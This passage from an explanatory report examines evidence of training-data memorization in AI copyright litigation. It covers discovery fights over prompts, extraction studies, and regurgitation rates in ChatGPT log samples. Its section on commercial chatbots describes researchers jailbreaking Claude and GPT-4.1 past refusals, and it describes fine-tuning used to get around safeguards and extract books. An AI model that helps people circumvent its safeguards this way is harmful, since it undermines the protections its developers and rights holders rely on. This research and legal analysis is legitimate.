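*Heppner* is an unreliable guide to civil cases, however. The civil rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit "by or for another party or its representative", which covers more than lawyers. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier civil decision from his own court that had protected material without proof that a lawyer directed its preparation. In the same month as *Heppner*, a Michigan court protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI material in an employment case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Arnold & Porter, that court reasoned that a party waives work product protection only by disclosing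 the material to an adversary or making such disclosure likely, and that AI programs are tools rather than persons.

That reasoning is a problem for people who sue AI companies. The employment plaintiff used a chatbot that her opponent did not run, but a lawyer who tests ChatGPT for a case against OpenAI sends every prompt to OpenAI. The courts in *Tremblay* and *Concord* still protected prompts that lawyers had entered into the opposing company's product. The company may have copies on its servers, but without the account names it may not be able to find them among millions of conversations. This is probably one reason OpenAI asked for account information in *Tremblay*.

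### Whether plaintiffs should have to disclose failures

Federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sue, and protecting their prompts from disclosure lets them do it thoroughly. Suppose one lawyer stops after the first success, while another tries 1,000 more prompts to check whether the result was a fluke. If both must disclose every prompt, the second gives the defendant 1,000 more potential exhibits than the first, so lawyers would soon learn to test less. Failed prompts can also reveal which theories a lawyer considered and dropped.

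The argument for disclosure is that without it, the plaintiff controls which results the court sees. A company can't challenge a success rate it doesn't know, and a selective exhibit can influence the public and settlement talks long before an expert runs a proper test. A drug company that published one patient's recovery and hid 999 failures would mislead people even if the recovery was real.

An order much narrower than those OpenAI and Anthropic requested could address most of both concerns. The plaintiff would disclose how many attempts it made, on how many works, and with which models and settings, but would keep the wording of the failed prompts private. A court needs the counts to judge how typical an example is, and they reveal little about legal strategy.

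### Letting each side run its own test

Illman was right that a company can't repeat a test it hasn't seen, but it can run a better one. By September 2026, both sides in the news publishers' cases had run better tests. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected works and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. The expert then used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 works, and ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of their content on average. OpenAI also says in the brief that the publishers' experts used 250 million prompts and extracted on average less than 4.4% of each work that they managed to copy in part.

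On OpenAI's figures, the 68,000 failures are informative. If each prompt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of seeing no success at all would be about 0.1%. But the outputs concern only 710 works. If the models had memorized one article in 1,000, a random sample of that size would miss every memorized article about half the time:

0.999⁷¹⁰ ≈ 49%

The test therefore gives good evidence about typical articles but much weaker evidence about the rare ones that a model has largely memorized. The Times may have been looking for those rare articles when it built Exhibit J.

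Running separate tests is a better way to learn how a model behaves than inspecting one lawyer's failed prompts, but either side can still choose a method that suits it. Separate tests also favour the party with more money and better access. OpenAI has its own models, while the publishers' experts used models that are not public, and a single novelist probably couldn't pay for 250 million prompts.

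Outside studies may not be neutral either. On its page about the Times lawsuit, OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it. It also says the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026.

A court can reduce these problems by settling the method in advance. In the same order that protected the music publishers' failed prompts, Van Keulen settled how to sample real conversations. The publishers wanted a sample with a 5% margin of error, and Anthropic proposed 25%. After questioning both sides' experts, she chose about 11.3% and ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million randomly selected pairs of prompts and outputs. The parties had agreed to assume that six in 100,000 pairs would be relevant, which would be about 300 in the sample.

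A judge could likewise set the works, prompts, models and number of tries for a prompting test before anyone sees a result. Both sides would then get all the results, including the failures, and neither would have to hand over its lawyers' files.

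## Extraction experiments by independent researchers

Computer scientists were extracting training data from language models years before the Times sued OpenAI. Their papers usually report how many texts the researchers tried and how often extraction failed, information that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to get from plaintiffs. But Cooper, a co-author of two of the studies below, writes that a growing share of the work comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits.

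### The 50-token standard

The standard test starts with 100 consecutive tokens from a text that the model probably saw in training. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and lets it write 50 more. The test succeeds only if these exactly match the remaining 50 tokens of the original (the suffix). In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating the test gives the same result. A chatbot might respond to a prefix by asking what the user wants done with it, so researchers have had to test chatbots in other ways.

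Fifty tokens are about 37 words, and coincidence becomes implausible well before that length. Suppose a model never saw a certain book but gives each correct token a 50% chance, which is generous for most prose. Five words are about seven tokens, so its chance of matching five particular words is:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

Its chance of matching 50 tokens is:

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

The five-word match would happen about once in 128 tries and the 50-token match about once in a quadrillion. The 50-token threshold is a convention, and a 40-token match would also be strong evidence. Researchers prefer a strict threshold because they consider falsely claiming memorization much worse than missing it.

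A long match can still mislead if the passage, such as a standard copyright notice, appears in thousands of other books. Researchers check for false matches by testing a negative control, such as a book published after the model's training ended. They can also test the same text on different models. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) describes a 2022 study that did this. Larger models trained on a certain dataset reproduced more of it, while larger models trained on other data did not, so better guessing by larger models could not fully explain the increase. Cooper considers this second method weaker, and it is hard to use for books and leading commercial models.

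### Computing the probability directly

The yes-or-no test can miss passages that a model often produces. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a 99% chance each. At the remaining position it gives the correct word 40% and a synonym 55%. Software that always picks the most likely token will write the synonym every time, so the test fails. Software that picks at random will reproduce the whole passage with a probability of:

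0.99⁴⁹ × 0.40 ≈ 24%

A user would therefore get the exact passage about once in four tries, although the standard test found nothing.

Probabilistic extraction computes this number directly. The researcher runs the model once on the complete passage, including the real suffix, records the probability the model assigns to each of the suffix's 50 tokens given all the text before it, and multiplies those probabilities. The researcher doesn't have to generate thousands of outputs and look for a match.

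When the prompt is known, the method makes much of the argument about failed attempts unnecessary. If a passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing, a user will need about 1,000 tries on average to get it, however many tries the plaintiff's tester made. The researcher needs the model's probabilities for each token. Anyone can get these from a downloaded model, but outsiders usually can't get them from a commercial chatbot. OpenAI has them for its own models, so it could compute the chance of each output in Exhibit J if it still has the version of GPT-4 that the Times tested.

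Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model must give the passage's 50 tokens an average probability of about 87% to reach it. A 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, an early Meta model, had a 35.2% chance of generating one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a user would get it about once in every three tries.

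The researchers chose 0.1% as a threshold for scientific evidence of memorization and say that copyright law may need a different one. If a user needs thousands of prompts to get a passage once, the practical risk may be small. But they note that in later work, with random selection turned off, they often got a nearly exact copy of such passages on the first try. A passage with a low chance of being copied exactly can therefore have a high chance of being copied with a few words changed, and a court would probably care about both.

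### Testing 200 books on 14 open models

Most earlier studies measured how much a model had memorized on average across its training data. An average is of limited use to a court, which has to rule on a particular work, so Cooper and colleagues tested individual books, using models whose weights anyone can download.

The researchers took a 100-token window at the start of a book and computed the probability that the model would produce the second half when given the first. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping windows. The overlap matters because a model may reproduce a sentence from one starting point and not from another a few words away. The results show which passages the model memorized and how easily they can be extracted.

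The 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers are known to have used to train several models. In more than 3,000 experiments, the amount memorized varied greatly by book and by model. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorized some books almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*.

Like the longer prompts in Exhibit J, the window test requires a copy of the book, because each prompt contains 50 tokens of its text. The researchers got around this by giving Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of the first Harry Potter chapter. The model then produced nearly the whole book, which is more than 300 pages long. They had turned off random selection, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the same settings should get the same text, and the result doesn't depend on discarding failed attempts.

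This is about as strong as evidence of memorization gets, and far stronger than a few paragraphs from a newspaper. Meta also released the weights to the public, so if they contain an infringing copy of the book, Meta has given that copy to everyone who downloaded the model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has distributed only the outputs.

Cooper and colleagues didn't test chatbots, though, and their results don't show what customers of OpenAI or Anthropic would receive.

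### Testing commercial chatbots

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. In August and September 2025, the researchers tested four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing the results.

The experiment had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the model a book's opening words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They moved on only if the answer reproduced at least 60% of the short target passage in one unbroken run. Gemini and Grok complied, but for Claude and GPT-4.1 the researchers used a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it announced the end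 of the book, or they reached a limit on requests.

They scored the output with a measure called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. It finds long blocks of output that match the book almost word for word, adds up their length and divides by the length of the book. If an 80,000-word novel has 8,000 words in such blocks, its score is 10%. Short matches don't count, however many there are. For the first Harry Potter book, the best run with each model gave these results:

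| Model | nv-recall | Attempts needed in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No jailbreak needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No jailbreak needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The Gemini and Grok results matter most for the claim that real users could receive copies. Given the first sentence of a Harry Potter book, which anyone can find, both models produced most of the novel without a jailbreak. The Claude result was more complete but harder to get, since few users would try 258 times to get past a refusal. It still shows that Claude contained a nearly complete copy behind its safeguards.

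GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% score covers only the text the researchers recovered before the refusal. The experiment can't show whether the model had memorized little else or the whole book. OpenAI could fairly cite the result as evidence that its safeguards worked, but not as evidence that its model contained only one chapter.

Harry Potter was an extreme case. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so they would probably recover less of a book picked at random. With Claude, they recovered at least 94% of each of four books, two in copyright and two in the public domain.

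Ahmed and colleagues present their results as specific to their experiments and make no general claim about how much of an average book a chatbot will reproduce. They chose the settings that recovered the most text from each model, and those settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the four companies. They also didn't try to find the most text that could be extracted from any model. They list the cost of the experiments as a limitation.

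Companies also withdraw commercial models. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. If a company retires a model completely, the other side can't rerun a test unless the company has kept the weights and a court orders access, so the original records matter much more.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Several developers sell it as a service so that businesses can adapt a model to their own needs.

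Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might. They then tested the models on 81 books that were not among the fine-tuning examples. They divided each book into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and asked the fine-tuned models 100 times per excerpt to write it from its summary in the author's style. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words.

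The researchers argue that this text came from the original training, relying mainly on experiments that varied the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors, whose books the fine-tuning could not have taught them. In a comparison using *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public domain novels worked about as well, while fine-tuning on artificial stories worked much less well.

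AI companies cite their safeguards when they argue fair use. Liu and colleagues compare this with the Google Books litigation, in which the courts accepted Google's scanning of whole books partly because Google kept the scans secure. They argue that this part of the defence becomes weaker if a customer can get around a model's safeguards with an ordinary commercial service.

Plaintiffs had asked Cooper about this paper. Cooper's critique, published in September 2026, is mostly about the measure used for the 85–90% figure.

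#### Five-word matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* measures book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside a matching run of five or more words in any of the outputs. The researchers first remove five-word runs that also appear in the prompt.

Cooper explains the problem with an invented 27-word excerpt in which a man named Oscar puts two cups on the table in a cold kitchen, waits for the kettle to boil and watches the rain. The summary mentions the kitchen, Oscar, the two cups, the kettle and the rain. In one output, Oscar rinses the kettle at dawn and sets "two cups on the table" before going outside. Those five words match the excerpt, and the summary doesn't contain that exact phrase, so they count as memorized. They already make up 19% of the excerpt.

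Each excerpt has 99 other outputs. Suppose one contains "waited for the kettle to boil" and another "rain streak across the window", both of which are in the excerpt. Coverage is now 16 of 27 words, or 59%, although no output has reproduced a complete sentence and any competent writer could have come up with all three phrases.

The measure also searches the whole book for each match. If "two cups on the table" appeared in one output and six times in the book, all six places would count. A book of 300 excerpts gets 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, so common phrases have many chances to match.

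The paper's own results show that coverage can differ widely from memorization. For Emily Henry's *Beach Read*, fine-tuned GPT-4o had 38% coverage, but the longest match between any single output and the excerpt it was meant to write was only 17 words, less than half the usual standard. Cooper counted 24 such results among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage of 20–51% and no such match longer than 20 words.

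#### Summaries that give away the text

The summaries make accidental matches more likely. Each was about half as long as its excerpt and kept the characters' names and the order of events. According to Cooper, the published code also instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. A good model could rebuild short pieces of the original from the names, objects and actions in the prompt. The removal step catches only exact runs of five words, so it misses a phrase whose words are scattered across a longer sentence in the summary.

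This also weakens another of the paper's arguments. Liu and colleagues found that the three models' coverage scores were very closely correlated across books, and took this as evidence that the models had memorized the same content. But all three models received the same summaries. If the summaries revealed many phrases from one book and few from another, the scores would tend to rise and fall together even if no model had memorized either book.

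#### The missing control and a later version

Cooper suggests a negative control, in which the researchers would run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on novels published after the models' training ended. Any coverage of those novels would have to come from common phrases or information leaked by the prompts.

The experiment with artificial stories is not a substitute, because it changed the fine-tuning data but not the test books. GPT-4o covered 6.3% of *The Handmaid's Tale* before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on artificial stories, but its longest match with the excerpt it was asked to write remained 18 words, so the extra 13 percentage points may have little to do with memorization. Liu and colleagues described the artificial-story results as "near-zero extraction" in the abstract they submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference. Cooper points out that 19.4%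 cannot count as near zero in the control and as memorization of a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

A later version of the paper does not cite Cooper's critique but includes new tests relevant to it. Liu and colleagues found an average coverage of 0.9% between pairs of unrelated books, and 11.1% between each book and the outputs their models had written for a different, unrelated book. In the main experiments, coverage averaged 35% when they fine-tuned and tested a model on the same author, and 49% when they fine-tuned it on Murakami and tested it on other authors.

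These controls partly address the objection about five-word matches. Common phrases seem to explain about 11 points of coverage, which is a lot but leaves most of the average unexplained. The controls don't address the objection about summaries, because a summary of one book reveals nothing about an unrelated one.

Another new test measured how much the summaries overlap with the excerpts. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, this overlap had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. That is good evidence that leaking summaries don't cause the long matches. It is weaker evidence about coverage, which also depends on the number of short matches. In the paper's breakdown by length, matches of only five to nine words account for more than three quarters of coverage. Testing the models on novels published after their training would still be better.

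#### The results that survive

Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. A model can't assemble 200 consecutive words of a novel from a summary by luck. Cooper also thinks fine-tuning could very plausibly reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization, and cites 2024 experiments in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT and extracted pieces of New York Times articles.

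Some books in the paper therefore remain strong examples. Fine-tuned GPT-4o produced a run of 425 words from *The Handmaid's Tale* and 551 separate runs longer than 20 words. In the later version of the paper, matches of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which is enough to conclude that the model memorized a great deal of the book without counting five-word matches. The 38% for *Beach Read* is not the same kind of evidence.

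Liu and colleagues also searched for the long matches in two large collections of web pages to investigate where the text came from. About 13% of the matches longer than 150 words were missing from both, even ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Since 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate library, they suspect that some developers trained on pirated copies. This evidence is circumstantial, because the two collections don't cover the whole web and a book's presence in a pirate library doesn't show that a particular developer downloaded it.

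#### Whether anyone would read a book this way

Liu and colleagues suggest that outputs like theirs could replace the originals and ask why anyone would then pay for access. Cooper replies that the outputs are scattered fragments, mixed with invented text and possibly out of order. Someone would need the real book both to write the summaries and to find the matching pieces.

The cost makes this even less attractive. Cooper faults the paper for not reporting it and estimates about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. That is about $140 for each of the 81 books, far more than the price of a paperback. The books required roughly 810 million tokens of output, which cost about $10,100 at a discounted price of $12.50 per million. The prompts account for most of the rest.

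However, $140 is cheap for a novelist who wants to know whether a model has memorized her book. Even with the roughly $300 that Cooper allows for fine-tuning, she could run the experiment on her own novel for less than $500 and rely only on matches longer than 37 words. The cost therefore weakens the case for market substitution much more than the case for memorization.

Fine-tuning makes the tested model different from the one that ordinary customers use. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote passages that followed the plots but rarely copied the wording, and its coverage of *Coraline* was under 8%. A plaintiff could use the fine-tuned result to argue that the original weights contain the book, but would need evidence from ChatGPT to argue that ChatGPT gives users copies.

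### Using privacy research in copyright cases

Lawyers also cite older studies that had nothing to do with copyright. Carlini led several of them and wrote his 2025 essay because both sides kept using them. In those studies, he wanted to know whether an attacker could recover private information from a model, such as a phone number or a medical record, and that aim affected what he looked for and how he counted it.

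Privacy researchers look for the worst case, because even one leaked medical record is a serious problem. Carlini therefore prompted models adversarially and stopped once he had shown that they could leak training data. In 2020, he and his colleagues confirmed 600 memorized examples in GPT-2, a small ancestor of ChatGPT. They had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand, and a third of them were memorized, so the 600 is a minimum. Some people have since compared it with the billions of examples in the training data and concluded that memorization is extremely rare, but neither that comparison nor the one-third figure gives the true rate for the whole training set.

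Defendants made a similar mistake with Carlini's 2023 study of image generators. In one court filing, they said that only 109 of 175 million generated images were copies or near-copies of training images. The researchers had produced those 175 million by generating 500 images for each of 350,000 training images. Carlini says the rate should be calculated from the 350,000 training images, which makes it 500 times higher, or about 0.03%. He warns against drawing conclusions about copyright even from that figure, because his team was looking for faces and other private information, and he doesn't know what a search for copyrighted art would have found.

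Plaintiffs have also overstated what the research shows. Getty Images cited the same study in its own lawsuit, although the study had found no copies of Getty's images. In a later study of ChatGPT, nearly all the memorized text that Carlini and his colleagues extracted was boilerplate found on many websites. That result is reason enough to warn a hospital against training a model on patient records, but it does little to support a novelist's claim, which depends on original expression.

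Carlini thinks lawyers can safely cite his papers only to show that models sometimes output their training data. That fact rules out the defence that a model cannot reproduce anything it was trained on, but it doesn't establish that a model has reproduced a particular plaintiff's work. He advises lawyers to collect their own evidence about the works and models in their case.

### What a result for one book can establish

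A court could draw firm conclusions about one book and one model from the Llama 3.1 70B experiment. The model contains a nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and someone with the weights can extract it with a prompt of a few words. The text must also have been in the training data, wherever Meta got it.

The result is much less useful to a novelist whose book is less famous. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, and few books are as popular as Harry Potter. The result is also weak evidence about another company's model, which may have had different training data. A plaintiff who sues over GPT-4.1 can cite the result to show that such memorization is possible, but still needs a test of GPT-4.1.

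Failing to extract the plaintiff's book would not prove that the model hadn't memorized it. The model may have refused, as GPT-4.1 did after one chapter, or the researchers may have chosen a prompt that didn't work. A defendant with access to the weights could get better evidence by computing the probability of every passage in the book, as Cooper and colleagues did for open models. If all the probabilities were negligible, that would be good evidence that the model had not memorized the book word for word, though a different starting point might still produce some passages.

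Cooper and colleagues warn that the variation between books complicates class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many. Suppose a class covers 10,000 books, and an expert tests a random sample of 200 and finds that the model has memorized large parts of ten. The best estimate for the whole class is about 500 such books, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 240 to 900. The court would then know that the model probably contains copies of work by hundreds of authors, but it would need to test the other 9,800 books to identify them all.

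## Experts' prompting tests and samples of real conversations

To find out what ordinary users receive from a chatbot, a court needs records of their conversations, because extraction experiments can't show this. In the OpenAI copyright cases, experts have searched up to 108 million ChatGPT conversations and sent more than 250 million prompts of their own. Most of the results are public only because OpenAI included them in its September 2026 briefs, and redactions hide much of the plaintiffs' account.

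### How the 20 million conversations came to court

In May 2024, the news publishers asked for chat logs related to their articles. OpenAI answered that it could not readily search for them. It said it compresses old conversations before moving them to long-term storage and would have to decompress billions of them to find the ones that mention the Times. Both sides settled on using a sample, but the publishers now say OpenAI's answer was misleading and have asked for sanctions.

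The publishers and OpenAI then argued about the size of the sample. According to OpenAI's brief to Judge Stein (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked Magistrate Judge Wang to order 120 million but eventually accepted OpenAI's number. They said they would keep asking for more, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

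The 20 million ChatGPT conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excludes business and education customers and API users.

In October 2025, the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it for the publishers' works and produce only the matches, while the publishers wanted all of it. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, saying that the company had not explained why its users needed more protection than they already had (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). A protective order restricted who could see the logs, and OpenAI was removing names and other identifying details.

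Wang also pointed to *Concord*, the music publishers' case, in which Anthropic was producing a whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered to do so. OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a letter to Wang that it had cited *Concord* only in its argument about sample size.

In early December, she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). She reasoned that conversations that reproduce articles bear on the publishers' claims, and that the others bear on OpenAI's defences. She then ordered OpenAI to give the authors the same logs. Stein affirmed her rulings on January 5, 2026. He noted that ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones the government taps, had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

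OpenAI had a serious privacy argument, since a conversation about someone's immigration status is just as private after the name is removed. News Plaintiffs (2025), as the five publishers call themselves in joint filings, dismissed the concern as a pretext. Even so, calculating a rate of copying requires the total number of conversations, and if OpenAI had produced only the matches, the publishers could not have checked what its search had missed. OpenAI also later relied on the conversations it had called irrelevant, because its count of 24 copied passages looks small beside the 19,999,976 other conversations that contained none.

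### The 88 million earlier conversations

OpenAI already had two other sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), it had assembled the larger set by June 2023 and removed identifying details from it. The news plaintiffs asked Wang for these conversations after questioning an OpenAI witness in January 2026. OpenAI called them incomplete and unrepresentative, and said they came from the same body of data as the 20 million conversations.

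In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed its filter against regurgitation. Bloomberg Law reported that she left her reasons for a later opinion. The older logs are useful because a filter can block copied text before the user sees it, so later conversations may not show what the model would have written without it. Together with the 20 million, these logs total 108 million, the size of the larger sample in OpenAI's briefs.

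### What the experts counted

OpenAI gives the rates for news articles in one brief, and OpenAI (2026) gives those for books in another:

| Works | Who counted | Rate of regurgitation | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| Times and Daily News articles | Publishers' experts | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis articles | Publisher's expert | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
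| Center for Investigative Reporting articles | Publisher's expert | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| Intercept articles | Publisher's expert | 0.000002% | 0.02 |
| Books | OpenAI's expert | 0.00007% | 0.7 |
| Books | Authors' side | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

OpenAI's expert found 24 instances for news and 14 for books, both in the 20 million. The authors' side found 31 in 108 million.

The highest of the publishers' rates is 55 times the lowest, though OpenAI calls them "similarly minute". The rates also can't all come from the same sample. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain only 0.4 of an instance, so its expert must have searched a larger set. Two instances in 108 million conversations would give about that rate.

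The publishers do not accept the 20 million conversations as a fair sample. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample but to let the publishers use it to show how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were mischaracterizing events and complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Until the court rules on the request, the publishers are seeking summary judgment over outputs against Microsoft alone, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

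The authors do claim that the models reproduce their books to users. Class Plaintiffs (2026), the group that includes the Authors Guild, devoted a section of their motion to this claim, but almost all of the evidence is redacted. They also quote an OpenAI presentation, according to which the training objective made models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The quote supports a claim about memorization but doesn't show how often users receive copies.

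OpenAI repeated its count of 24 when it opposed the publishers' motion on October 23, and the court had not yet ruled, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

### How precise the counts are

The count of 24 instances would probably differ in another random sample of 20 million conversations. If the instances are independent, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15.4 to 35.7 instances, or between one in 1.3 million conversations and one in 560,000. For the 14 instances from books, the interval is about 7.7 to 23.5. If one determined user was responsible for several instances, both intervals should be wider.

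The parties in *Concord* argued over the same kind of uncertainty. When a sample contains k relevant items, the 95% margin of error, as a share of the rate itself, is roughly:

1.96 / √k

At the rate they had assumed, six relevant pairs in 100,000, each margin requires a sample of this size:

| Margin of error | Relevant pairs needed | Pairs to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Anthropic's proposal) | 61 | 1 million |
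| 11.3% (the judge's choice) | 300 | 5 million |
| 5% (the publishers' proposal) | 1,537 | 26 million |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many pairs, so a seemingly small disagreement about precision became a dispute over some 25 million records.

Anthropic supported its proposal with a declaration by one of its data scientists, Olivia Chen. The declaration cited a real article from a statistics journal but gave the wrong title and authors. One of Anthropic's lawyers had asked Claude to format the reference, and nobody caught the errors Claude introduced. Magistrate Judge van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation and wrote that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. The mistake didn't affect the arithmetic, and she still chose a sample much closer to Anthropic's proposal than to the publishers'.

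OpenAI's sample is much larger than Anthropic's, with 95 million outputs from 20 million conversations, compared with 5 million outputs in *Concord*. But verbatim copying is so rare that OpenAI's sample contains only 24 instances, which gives a margin of error of about 40%. At the same rate, the 120 million conversations that the publishers requested would have contained about 144 instances, reducing the margin to 16%. The 1.4 billion they originally requested would have reduced it to about 5%.

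That extra precision would probably not have changed much, because a judge who thinks one copy in 800,000 conversations is harmless will probably think the same of one in 560,000. If the sample is misleading, the more likely reasons are the choice of conversations and what the experts counted.

### Scaling up to all conversations

An estimate of how many copies ChatGPT has produced in total depends on how many conversations the sample represents. The National Law Review describes the 20 million sampled conversations as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, but also says OpenAI has preserved tens of billions of logs. These figures can't both be true, because 20 million is 0.5% of 4 billion.

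"Tens of billions" is more likely to be right. The publishers say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs after the Times sued. The larger total also fits their first proposal better, which was for a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. That would be more than a third of 4 billion, an oddly large share for a sample. The 0.5% may be a slip for 0.05%, which would imply 40 billion logs.

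The sample contained 24 instances of copied news text, a rate of 1,200 per billion conversations. For 20 billion conversations, that is about 24,000 instances, with a 95% interval from 15,000 to 36,000. For 40 billion, all three numbers double. Using the same data, OpenAI can say that 99.9999% of conversations contain no copied news text, and the publishers can say that ChatGPT has copied their articles tens of thousands of times.

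The larger number is uncertain because some of the preserved logs may date from after November 2024, when the sample ends, and the rate may have changed since then. It also doesn't apply to the products people use in late 2026, which run on newer models.

### What changes the rate

#### The choice of denominator

Most ChatGPT conversations aren't about newspaper articles, and including them in the sample lowers the rate of verbatim copying. According to OpenAI, the publishers and their expert estimated in 2025 that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would have some particular relevance to the case, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. If all 24 instances are among them, ChatGPT copied text verbatim in 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations.

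That range depends on a rough estimate made before anyone searched the sample, but it measures something different from OpenAI's 0.00012%. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to obtain copies of articles, while the higher range is closer to how often copying occurs when a conversation concerns the publishers' work at all.

Counting conversations also favours OpenAI against small publishers. Suppose a magazine has published 100 articles and ChatGPT copied from each in a separate conversation among the 20 million. OpenAI could report a rate of only 0.0005%, even though it had copied from every article. A count of works would show this, and it may matter more for damages, because the publishers have asked Stein to rule that statutory damages be awarded per article.

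Counting outputs instead of conversations would lower OpenAI's rates further. The 14 instances from books amount to one in 1.4 million conversations, or one in 6.8 million outputs.

#### The length and closeness of a match

The longest verbatim passages from news articles that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 are no longer than 32 words, and the other two are 67 and 122. Most of these passages are too short to meet researchers' test for memorization, which requires about 37 words. Using that test would have lowered the OpenAI expert's count further, so the count was not low because the expert required very long matches.

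OpenAI adds that no passage made up more than 0.017% of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the 122-word match, which would be 0.017% of a book only if the book had more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*.

A looser rule would find more matches but also more false ones. For example, a politician's 25-word statement may appear in dozens of newspapers, and none of them owns it. The Times and the Daily News group recognize this problem in their evidence about training data. They remove quotations before comparing their articles with text in the defendants' copy, and they seek judgment only for articles that match closely.

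OpenAI describes its count for books as "verbatim or near-verbatim" but its count for news only as "verbatim", so an article with one word changed in every sentence might not be among the 24. Neither count is meant to include summaries, although Stein let the authors' claim over outputs go ahead because of a detailed summary and an outline for a sequel. OpenAI says such summaries are no different from those available for free online. That may be a good answer, but the 14 book instances don't help establish it.

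#### Redactions

OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before fact discovery ended. The publishers say that version still hides many names and web addresses, including their own, and that this hampered their searches.

Redactions can break up a match. If a redaction removes a person's name from the middle of a 40-word copied passage, an exact-text search finds two passages of about 20 words each, and a search that requires 25 words in a row misses the copy. News articles contain many names, so the redactions probably lowered the counts, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

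#### The filter and web browsing

The published counts suggest that copying was less frequent in the 88 million conversations from before the filter than in the later 20 million, although one would expect the reverse. If the authors' 31 instances include the 14 that OpenAI's expert found, the earlier conversations contain only 17, or about 0.2 per million, compared with 0.7 per million in the 20 million.

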